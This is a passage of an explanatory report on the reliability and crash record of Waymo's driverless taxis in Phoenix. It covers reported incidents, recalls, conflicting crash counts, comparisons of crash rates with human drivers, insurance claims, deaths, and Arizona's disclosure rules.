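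Waymo said the delay lasted five minutes, and it refunded the fare, according to ABC15's *Waymo passenger gets stuck in a roundabout on way to Sky Harbor*. The company later said a software update had fixed the problem.

Johns's ride would score well on most of the measures in the table because the car kept moving and he got to the airport only slightly late. "Unplanned stops" should therefore include any period of more than two minutes when the car makes no progress towards its destination, even if it is moving. A count of calls between riders and support would also help, because a problem that causes very little delay may still alarm a rider.

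### Wrong lanes, rail tracks and police scenes

On 19 June 2024 a Phoenix police officer stopped a Waymo that had driven into oncoming traffic near roadworks. According to dispatch records cited by Police1, a news site for police officers, the car also ran a red light and "freaked out". The officer had to explain the problem over the phone to a customer service representative.

Waymo said that inconsistent construction signs led the car into the wrong lane and that something then blocked it from returning for about 30 seconds. The signs may well have been confusing, but half a minute facing oncoming traffic is still a serious failure. Because there was no collision, it wouldn't appear in a crash count.

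Nine weeks later, two recent graduates saw a Waymo heading towards oncoming traffic near Arizona State University's Tempe campus, and said it had a passenger inside (Buono, 2024, *Self-driving car filmed driving the wrong way down Tempe road*). The two events may share a cause, but too little is public about the second to know.

Traffic tickets would be a poor way to count such events. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), the local television news operation Arizona's Family found many Waymos that never received a citation for behavior police officers thought deserved one.

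On 7 January 2026 a passenger fled a Waymo after it drove on Phoenix's light-rail tracks, where a train could not have steered around it. The entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, rests on a single report from Arizona's Family. That report is good enough evidence that the event happened, but it doesn't establish why the car was on the tracks or how close a train came.

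Autonomous vehicles' behaviour at emergency scenes became a national issue that summer. On 8 July the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of the vehicles about "a disturbing trend" of cars interfering with police, ambulances and fire engines. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), Morrison listed cars that had driven into active scenes, blocked emergency crews or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. Axios thought Waymo was plainly the letter's main target.

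A month earlier, on 5 June, an empty Waymo in Phoenix entered a police perimeter near Sky Harbor while officers were looking for an armed suspect. Waymo said the car had reached a blocked road and rerouted into a nearby car park, where it looped for several minutes before leaving. Officers shone flashlights into it, according to *Waymo Robotaxi Wanders Into Phoenix Police Manhunt Near Sky Harbor* (2026), published by Hoodline, an AI-assisted local site. Rerouting is sensible for an ordinary road closure, but here it took the car further into an area police were trying to keep clear.

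Accounts conflict about a second incident in Phoenix. On the night of 20 November 2026, police were investigating a crash on Glendale Avenue that had seriously injured two people. Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026) first gives a version in which a Waymo drove through the police tape and got stuck in the intersection, and an officer called Waymo's support line to get it out.

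In Waymo's milder account, its empty car had already stopped when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a patrol SUV. The tape came loose and fell in front of the car, which inched forward until the officer signalled it to stop. After the officer spoke to support, the car backed up and left by another street.

The public video may not settle this. Christiansen (2026), in *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, says it shows the crossing, but Cedar News' *Waymo Drives Into Arizona Crash Scene* (2026) reports that the car had crossed the tape before the recording began. Waymo's cameras probably captured the whole event, so the company could resolve the dispute by releasing the footage. In both accounts, an officer at a serious crash had to stop and deal with an empty taxi.

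### What the recalls reveal

Waymo issued its first recall after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix in December 2023, while a tow truck was pulling it improperly. The software had incorrectly predicted how the towed vehicle would move, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*. Towed vehicles are harder to predict because they follow the tow truck, which may not take them where their own wheels or headlights point.

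Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished in January, then announced the recall of about 444 vehicles. The two crashes are separate events in a crash count, although they resulted from the same software fault.

The second recall followed a failed pick-up in Phoenix. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo pulling over for a passenger in an alley hit a telephone pole at low speed, according to Valdes-Dapena in *Waymo recalls driverless cars*. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo a week earlier, partly over collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

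Hahne (2024) reported in *Waymo vehicle crashes 1 week after federal investigation launched into accidents* that Phoenix police called the damage minor, while Valdes-Dapena describes the car as severely damaged. Both could be right, because a light impact can ruin expensive sensors without doing much damage to the bodywork.

The software had "assigned a low damage score" to the pole, according to *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* (Hope, 2024). The score presumably estimates how much damage hitting an object would cause, so the car did too little to avoid a solid wooden pole when it chose its path. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and similar permanent objects. It also added a hard road edge to its maps between such objects and the drivable part of the road, according to WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles* (2024). The software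 change should help at any pole, but the map change helps only where Waymo has marked an edge.

Waymo installed these changes between 29 May and 6 June, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo recalls entire fleet after one hits utility pole* (2024). News of the recall came out about a week later. As with the towed pickup, the recall put the defect on record only after Waymo had repaired it, too late to warn the public.

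Recalls are still some of the best evidence about individual failures, because the company must state a cause and a remedy and treat the failure as one that could happen again. After the Chandler cone incident, more than two years before its first recall, Waymo could simply call the situation unusual.

The recalls can't be used to estimate how often these faults occur. The towed-pickup recall covered 444 vehicles, the pole recall 672 and the freeway recall 3,871, but the numbers rose because the fleet grew. One collision was enough to prompt a recall of every car Waymo had. To estimate how often the pole fault caused trouble, an outsider would need to know how many times the cars had pulled over near poles, including the times they didn't hit one.

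Recalls also leave out faults that only waste people's time, because those aren't safety defects. A likely example is the jam of driverless cars that a software fault caused in Phoenix, probably in 2022 or 2023. According to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Waymo says software glitch caused a driverless traffic jam in Phoenix*, Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet within 24 hours and denied that too many people had ordered cars to the same place.

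Waymo has also issued recalls over flooded roads and stopped school buses. The recalls matter in Phoenix to the extent that cars there run the same software as cars elsewhere. Flooding is a concern during Arizona's summer storms. Waymo can avoid flooded roads by pausing the service, but it then accepts a smaller share of ride requests.

### Why these stories give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of trips, and neither is public for Phoenix. The number of trips can be guessed from Waymo's mileage. In late 2024, Waymo reported about 150,000 paid trips and a million miles a week, or nearly seven miles per trip. At that ratio, the 92.1 million miles Waymo reports for Phoenix would represent about 14 million trips.

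This section describes about a dozen Phoenix-area failures. Dividing that number by 14 million trips gives less than one failure per million trips, which would make Waymo extremely reliable.

Johnson's experience suggests a very different rate. He estimated that Waymo had sent roadside help to his rides four or five times in 2,400 miles. If those miles cover the roughly 170 rides he had documented by then, he needed help about 25 times per thousand rides. At that rate, Waymo would have sent help about 350,000 times across Phoenix, which is hard to believe. Johnson doubted that he was a typical rider, and some of his rides took place when the technology was much less mature.

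The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 30,000, and the true figure could be almost anywhere between them. The lower estimate counts only failures that became news. Johnson and Johns both filmed their rides and posted the videos, but a passenger who sits at a kerb for 15 minutes and gets a refund has little reason to contact the news media.

News coverage can also exaggerate how often the cars fail. Several outlets reported the Chandler cones and the police tape, so a count of articles would include the same failure more than once. An increase in bad stories from one year to the next does not necessarily mean that the cars are getting worse. Waymo drove 48% more miles in Phoenix in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, so a constant failure rate per mile would have produced 48% more failures.

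### What police records can count

Police and federal records provide actual counts, but almost all of them are of crashes. azbikelaw's *What happens when a Waymo is at fault in a crash*, a post on a personal blog about Arizona traffic law, compares several of them.

| Source of the count | Period | Arizona crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports, as counted by Arizona's Family | 2021 to 2024 | At least 202 |
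| Waymo's downloadable crash file | September 2020 to December 2024 | 188, of which 61 police-reported |
| Police reports that Arizona's Family collected | Not stated | 71 |
| Police records in Focal News' account | September 2020 to December 2024 | 88 |
| Waymo's 61 police-reported crashes that also appear in state records | September 2020 to December 2024 | 28 |

The number of police-reported crashes is therefore 28, 61, 71 or 88, depending on the source. The blogger could not explain why more than half of Waymo's 61 crashes were missing from the state's database. Some may have fallen below the state's threshold for property damage, but four of the missing crashes involved a reported injury and should have been included regardless of the damage. The blogger also found two crashes in state records that Waymo's file listed as not police-reported.

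Officers blamed the Waymo in 13% of the 71 crashes, according to Arizona's Family. The blog post later gives this as 18%, or 13 crashes, probably because its author confused 13% with 13. The 13% figure, about nine crashes, fits the investigation's finding that officers cleared the Waymo 87% of the time.

Even a perfect crash count would leave out some crashes that Waymo helped to cause. Arizona's Family found at least one case in Chandler in which a Waymo's confused driving led other vehicles to crash, though nothing touched the Waymo. Legal fault also doesn't settle whether a Waymo's stop was sensible. In a 2020 case that Phoenix New Times reported from police records, a police officer blamed a rear-end collision on a Waymo's sudden stop, but the officer was the one cited.

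The 88 crashes come from Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026). The other driver left the scene in 43 of them, a rate per mile 2.4 times that of human drivers in Maricopa County. Waymo responds that it may report such incidents more consistently than people do, which is plausible for minor scrapes. Some of the drivers may also have left because they were confused. One in Chandler walked up to the Waymo with her licence and registration and left when she found nobody to give them to.

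Tallies of Arizona crashes in 2025 and 2026 need careful handling if they come from the same federal reports, because counting rows in the federal file gives too high a number. When the blogger downloaded the file in May 2025, it had 305 Waymo entries for Arizona, about 100 more than the crashes Arizona's Family counted through 2024. A few months of new crashes may explain some of the difference, but repeat filings probably explain much of it. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had to remove hundreds of redundant records from the national data, along with incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred, according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

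Police dispatch logs could help count some of the failures that don't involve a crash, since they recorded the wrong-way car of June 2024. Chandler and Tempe have already released reports on every Waymo-related case from January 2020 onwards, after Phoenix New Times requested them under the state's public records law. Similar requests to the police and fire departments of every city in the service area would give a minimum count of blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes. That count would miss stranded passengers who never called the police. Only Waymo can count those, and it refused to tell Phoenix New Times how often its cars' self-driving had failed in Chandler.

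## Crash rates in Phoenix: Waymo's figures and the outside checks

Waymo's cars drive tens of millions of miles in Phoenix, so they could have hundreds of crashes there and still be safer than human drivers. Researchers therefore compare Waymo's crashes per mile with the rate for people driving on similar roads. Waymo publishes one such comparison, which now runs through June 2026, and Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made a separate one for 2021 to 2024. Both put Waymo's Phoenix crash rate more than 70% below the human rate, but their results differ on how Phoenix compares with other cities.

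### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo calculates its crash rates from the reports it must send to NHTSA. It counts each of its cars that was driving with nobody in the driver's seat and made contact in the crash, whoever was at fault. It leaves out cars in legal parking spaces because police data don't count parked cars as crashed vehicles either. It then divides the count by its rider-only miles. In Phoenix, about 52 injury crashes over 92.1 million miles is a rate of 0.56 per million miles.

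Waymo's crash rate and the human rate must count the same thing. A collision between two ordinary cars involves two human-driven vehicles, but a collision between an ordinary car and a Waymo involves only one Waymo. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both rates. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would overstate Waymo's relative rate by more than 70%.

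Waymo bases its human benchmark on police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose people crash four times per million miles downtown and once per million in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 1.6 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does three-fifths of its driving downtown, a fairer benchmark is 2.8, the rate people would have if they drove in the same places. Waymo does this calculation for small squares of the map.

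It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. This may make Waymo look worse than it should, since crash rates are generally higher late at night, when a taxi service may do a larger share of its driving than ordinary motorists do.

### Waymo's Phoenix results

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate count: Waymo, and expected at the human rate |
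|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 52, against 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.32 | 77% lower | 28, against 122 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.08 | 0.92 | 92% lower | 7, against 85 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.10 | 90% lower | 1, against 9 or 10 |

The rates are Waymo's, and multiplying them by its Phoenix mileage gives the counts in the last column.

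The injury result depends partly on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human benchmark would fall from 1.95 to about 1.33, and Waymo's rate would be 57% lower instead of 71%. Some correction is reasonable, because Waymo has to report every alleged injury and ordinary drivers often don't. But the 32% underreporting rate is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true rate may vary by location.

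The airbag figures avoid this problem because they need no correction and a deployed airbag is hard to overlook or exaggerate. If crashes happen independently, the 28 airbag crashes put the true reduction between about 67% and 85%, with 95% confidence. The airbag reduction is probably the most dependable of Waymo's Phoenix results.

The serious-injury result is much less certain. Waymo told Focal News that its cars had cut serious-injury crashes in Phoenix by 90%. This matches its data, which include one such crash where nine or ten would be expected, but a count that small is compatible with a true reduction anywhere from about 41% to more than 99%.

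### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh and colleagues used the same federal crash reports. Waymo accounts for crashes that human drivers don't report by adding them to the human crash count. The Institute's researchers instead left the human records unchanged and removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Federal records, July 2021 to December 2024, all companies | 1,692 |
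| Separate incidents, without duplicate filings | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes a person would have reported, or might have | 159 |
| Those involving a Waymo | 89 |
| Those with no human driver in the Waymo | 64 |
| Those in Phoenix | 31 |

The researchers narrowed 977 incidents to 736 by removing those on private property, those with a person driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also dropped two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

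They then read the written account of every remaining crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They aimed to ignore damage to expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but generally did not if a person complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three authors had to agree on how to classify a crash, and all three discussed any crash where that didn't happen.

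The researchers also allowed the answer "maybe" and counted it as a yes. This worked against Waymo, because 39 of its 64 driverless crashes were maybes. Counting only the 25 clear cases would have put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate instead of 68%.

Teoh and colleagues calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes in state databases and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration. They excluded freeway crashes and miles because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time. Across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles over 222 billion miles.

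In Phoenix, Waymo had 31 crashes over 28.2 million miles, or 1.10 per million miles, which is 76% lower than the rate of 4.63 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 0.25 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.33.

The study gives no margin of error for Phoenix, but the crash count is enough to calculate one. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the 95% interval around 31 crashes runs from 21.1 to 44.0. Dividing by 28.2 million miles gives 0.75 to 1.56 crashes per million miles, so the true rate was probably 66% to 84% below the human rate. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty because it is based on more than 441,000 crashed vehicles. The injury result is based on only seven Waymo crashes, so its interval is wider, from about 62% to 93% below the human rate.

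Official mileage for Phoenix fell by 18% from 2023 to 2024, but the number of crashes hardly changed, so the human crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in the state's reporting. Using only data from 2021 to 2023 makes little difference to the comparison. The human rate is then 4.39, and Waymo's rate is 75% lower.

### How much depends on the researchers' judgement

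The Institute's result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers discarded. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, or 83% above the human rate.

That would be an unfair comparison, since most people don't call the police about a scratched bumper. In Waymo's own Phoenix data, 39% of the vehicle collisions changed the speed of both vehicles by less than 1 mile per hour. Still, the researchers may have misjudged some of the 308 crashes they discarded. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly discard 139 of the 308, or 45%.

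A later attempt to repeat the coding suggests a much smaller error. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model code the federal crash accounts using similar instructions. On a comparable set of crashes, the model labelled 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, while the Institute's researchers labelled 21.6%. If the same difference applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, their rate would be about 60% below the human rate instead of 68%.

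Police records offer another check for Phoenix, but the conflicting counts discussed earlier, such as the 88 crashes in Focal News' account, lead to very different crash rates. Of the 30 crashes in the state database, Waymo listed 28 as reported to police and two as unreported.

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local police records | 88 | 3.1 | 33% lower |
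| Waymo's own list of police-reported crashes | 61 | 2.2 | 53% lower |
| Waymo crashes found in the state database | 30 | 1.1 | 77% lower |
| Crashes the Institute judged reportable | 31 | 1.1 | 76% lower |

The state database is the closest match, because the Institute's human-driver crashes also come from it, and its 30 Waymo crashes almost equal the Institute's 31. The local police records probably make Waymo look worse than it should. Waymo may report minor crashes more consistently than people do, and the 88 crashes may include some on private property or with a person at the wheel of the Waymo car.

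But nobody has explained why more than half of Waymo's police-reported crashes are missing from the state database. If officers are less likely to file a full report when one car has no driver, the close match with the Institute's count is misleading, and the Phoenix reduction for crashes of all kinds could be well below 76%. This would affect the injury and airbag results less, because police are more likely to record serious crashes whoever is involved.

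### Why Phoenix ranks first in one study and fourth in another

On 1 October 2026 the Phoenix television station ABC15 published a story by Archer (2026), *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*. According to the story, a "new study" showed that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix.

The study is almost certainly the Insurance Institute's, published that July. Of the study's four cities, Phoenix had the largest reduction and the lowest Waymo crash rate. In Waymo's data, however, the injury reduction is smaller in Phoenix (71%) than across all cities (82%), and Austin has the lowest Waymo injury rate. Of the five cities in Waymo's data, only Los Angeles has a smaller injury reduction than Phoenix.

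Comparing Phoenix with San Francisco shows where the difference comes from.

| Measure, per million miles | Phoenix: Waymo, human | San Francisco: Waymo, human |
|---|---|---|
| Institute, all reportable crashes | 1.10, 4.63 (76% lower) | 1.56, 2.40 (35% lower) |
| Institute, injury crashes | 0.25, 1.33 (81% lower) | 0.31, 1.27 (75% lower) |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.56, 1.95 (71% lower) | 0.67, 6.71 (90% lower) |

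Waymo's own crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco are similar on every measure. The Waymo rates in the Institute's study are based on 31 crashes in Phoenix and 25 in San Francisco. Even if Waymo drove equally well in both cities, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the study's about one time in five.

The human rates differ far more. Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so its records should include more minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for this in their main results.

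The damage threshold probably does not explain the whole difference, because Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco but a human crash rate of 4.01. Police around San Francisco probably also record unusually few minor crashes, since injury crashes make up 53% of the human total there, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Among injury crashes alone, where the threshold matters less, Waymo's advantage is nearly the same in San Francisco and Phoenix.

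Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is the outlier in the opposite direction. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers it from 6.71 to about 4.6, still more than three times the Institute's 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most, many of them in the dense city centre, while the Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay.

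In Phoenix, the same step lowers Waymo's benchmark from 1.95 to 1.33, which matches the Institute's figure exactly. The match is probably partly luck, since the two groups used different areas and years. But it makes the Phoenix comparison easier to trust than San Francisco's, where the two estimates of the human rate are very different.

David Kidd, a co-author of the Institute's study, cautioned against ranking the cities when the Phoenix public radio station KJZZ asked him why Waymo did better in Phoenix. With only 64 crashes in total, he said, "we can't put any strength behind a claim like that" (KJZZ, *Study shows Waymos get in 68% fewer crashes than humans*, 2026).

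An insurance pricing model published in June 2026 also gives limited weight to any one city's record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) combines each city's Waymo crash record with the average across cities, giving the city's own record between 12% and 46% of the weight.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a crash report. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to count third-party liability claims, in which people outside the company seek payment for damage or injury. Jang reports that Waymo's cars drew nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Those rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than for human drivers in the same areas.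 An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims.

The larger study also compared Waymo with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, which tests whether Waymo's advantage comes mainly from having newer cars with better brakes and safety features. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer cars apparently aren't the main reason.

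Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. At the human rate there would have been about 25, so the true reduction could range from roughly 71% to 99%. Waymo also took part in the research and supplied the mileage. The headline results combine all four cities.

Claims measure responsibility more than crash involvement, because a driver who runs into a stopped Waymo has little reason to expect money from Waymo's insurer. If other people cause most of Waymo's crashes, claims should fall by more than crashes, so the 88% and 92% reductions in claims don't contradict the Institute's 68% reduction in crashes.

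### Which crashes Waymo avoids

Waymo's cars have avoided some kinds of crashes much more than others. Across all its cities, Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It reports seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and nine with cyclists, compared with 65. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 reported and 169 expected, and these make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

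In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, dated November 2026, Jang also compared crash types without using mileage. The analysis calculates the share of an operator's crashes that belongs to each type, so it can cover companies that don't publish their miles, but it can't show which company or driver crashes less often. About four-fifths of the 576 driverless incidents from 2021 to 2024 involved a Waymo.

Crashes in which one car turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up less than half as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes, except in one estimate that put their share at 56% of the human figure. Both types made up a smaller share under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang used, but the finding on turning crashes depends more on the AI model having read the crash accounts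 correctly.

The automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers in general, the two numbers are equal, because every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

Some critics blame these crashes on how Waymo's cars drive. Focal News lists sudden braking among the reasons experts give for Waymo's many hit-and-runs. Kidd told KJZZ that the cars struggle with human drivers, who may not expect them to follow the rules so closely.

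The evidence so far doesn't show that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. The Institute's study counted 13 such crashes, a rate 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymo's cars may still brake more abruptly than they need to. If so, smoother braking could prevent some of the remaining crashes.

Waymo answers that its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits a Waymo that has stopped unexpectedly. They do, but they leave out crashes in which a driver swerves around the Waymo and hits someone else. Waymo excludes these because police data for human drivers leave out vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it would hide harm if robotaxis cause such crashes more often than human drivers do.

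The crash accounts may also favour the companies that write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but Jang's AI model identified it as such from the written account in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues judged from the accounts that Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in 11 of its 64 driverless crashes, so the true number could be higher, though the total of 64 would stay the same.

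### Deaths and serious injuries

A motorcyclist died in a crash involving a Waymo in Tempe on 14 September 2025. The crash happened at about 1:20 am near Rural Road and Apache Boulevard, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's federal report, gives the company's account. The empty Waymo had its turn signal on and was slowing to turn right into a parking lot while yielding to a pedestrian crossing the entrance. The motorcycle hit the Waymo's rear left corner from behind, which threw the rider into the road. A car in the next lane then ran over the rider and drove away. Police later found the driver, an Arizona State University student.

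According to Waymo, its car was moving at 8 miles per hour when the motorcycle hit it. Judging by the company's account, the car did nothing obviously wrong. The crash still counts in Waymo's figures, which include every crash regardless of fault.

It is probably also the only crash counted in Waymo's Phoenix rate for serious injury or worse, since that category includes deaths and the published rate and percentage fit a count of one. If so, there was no other fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo around Phoenix through June 2026. Waymo was not involved in the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, also in Tempe.

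One death is too few to show whether Waymo prevents fatal crashes. In the Institute's data, human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about two over the 92.1 million miles Waymo drove in Phoenix. Even if Waymo were no safer than human drivers, there would be about a 40% chance of one or no fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths.

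Waymo points instead to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, in which its software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and the first result was easier to achieve because replacing the reckless driver removed the cause of the crash.

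A single crash can noticeably change the serious-injury figure. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If the Tempe death is the one crash in Waymo's Phoenix count, the Scottsdale crash isn't in it. Waymo adds a crash to this category only after a police report confirms how bad the injury was, so Waymo may still have been waiting for the report, or the police may have rated the injury as less severe. Including the crash would change the Phoenix reduction from 90% to about 79%.

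The Van Buren Street crash of 16 November 2026 happened too late to be included in the June figures. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that it left one person with life-threatening injuries and two others hurt. The Machine Record reports that the person in critical condition was driving the vehicle that hit the first Waymo.

Because Waymo counts crashed vehicles, this single event could add two to its serious-injury total. If Waymo keeps driving at its early-2026 pace, it will have driven about 116 million miles in Phoenix by the end of the year. Three crashed vehicles over that distance would put its rate about 75% below the human rate. That count would include vehicles that were stopped or slowing when someone else hit them, as all three were.

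### What critics dispute

One objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because human crash rates include crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer crashes than the average driver doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", but they defend using the average because it describes how people really drive.

Waymo makes a similar defence and adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix might still be lower than theirs. If careful drivers had half as many crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate in the Institute's study would be 52% lower than theirs.

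For a passenger, the more useful comparison is with taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers. KFYI's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026) describes research by Hunter College and the group Open Plans that reached an unfavourable conclusion about Waymo, and attributes the result to Waymo's lower mileage. Lower mileage makes a crash rate less certain but wouldn't in itself raise it. New York's traffic is also very different from Phoenix's, and crash rates vary a great deal between cities. Waymo says that no public source gives both the crashes and the mileage of taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Without such a source, the Phoenix figures can't show whether a Waymo is safer than an Uber.

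Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt. In the Institute's study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos had nobody aboard. Of the crashes involving empty Waymos, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving Waymos with passengers.

Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in severity between crashes of automated and human-driven cars. About 28% of the automated cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. When the automated cars carried passengers, the share was 44%. The lack of passengers affects how often a crash causes an injury, not how often the cars crash.

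Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The airbag argument is convincing in Phoenix, where the reduction is slightly larger for airbag crashes (77%) than for injury crashes (71%). A rough adjustment of the Institute's data also supports Waymo's reply. If empty cars had produced injuries as often as occupied ones, Waymo's injury rate across the four cities would have been about 74% below the human rate instead of 81%.

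Empty cars also add traffic. A robotaxi may drive several miles to collect someone who would otherwise have driven straight from home, and enough extra miles would cancel out the benefit of a lower crash rate per mile. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% for that to happen, but its Phoenix figures support a higher threshold. Its injury crash rate there is 71% below the human one, so it could drive about 3.4 miles for every human mile it replaces before injury crashes increased. The argument is weaker for passengers who would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, because those trips replace no human driving.

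A stronger objection is that the Institute had to rely on crash accounts written by Waymo and mileage provided by the company. Waymo also lists the Institute among its research partners, and Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for studies of this kind with several Waymo employees. The Institute used its own method and criticised gaps in the federal data, but the information it analysed came largely from Waymo.

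A small error in the mileage would barely change the result. If Waymo had overstated its Phoenix miles by 10%, the Institute's 76% reduction would become 74%. The difference would disappear only if Waymo had reported more than four times the miles it actually drove. Omitting a crash that involved an injury or an airbag deployment would also be risky for Waymo, because another driver, an insurer or the police would usually know about it.

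Combining several years of driving could hide the effect of a software change. In the Institute's study, Waymo's Phoenix crash rate fell from 1.53 per million miles in 2023 to 0.96 in 2024, but with only 10 crashes in the first year and 20 in the second, the drop could easily be chance. Waymo says splitting its record into shorter periods would make the results less certain, but with 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, it now has enough driving to publish airbag and injury rates for each year.

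None of these rates covers freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and the Institute's data end before Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public. In the four cities the Institute studied, about 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. When Waymo resumes freeway trips in Phoenix, passengers will have no published crash rate for that part of the ride.

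## What Waymo must disclose in Arizona and what it publishes by choice

Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes in Phoenix, but it publishes the number of miles it drives there by choice and could stop.

Most of the federal crash data on the Phoenix service are required and public. Arizona also requires ride-hailing companies to keep a record of each trip, but nobody publishes those records. Waymo publishes its mileage by choice. Most of the information that would show whether the service is dependable is either withheld or never reported to anyone.

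### What Arizona asks for

Arizona set out to attract self-driving cars and has never required much of their makers. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support testing on public roads, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. A licensed person still had to monitor and operate each vehicle. When Uber moved its test cars to the state the following year, the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that there were "no special permits or licensing required".

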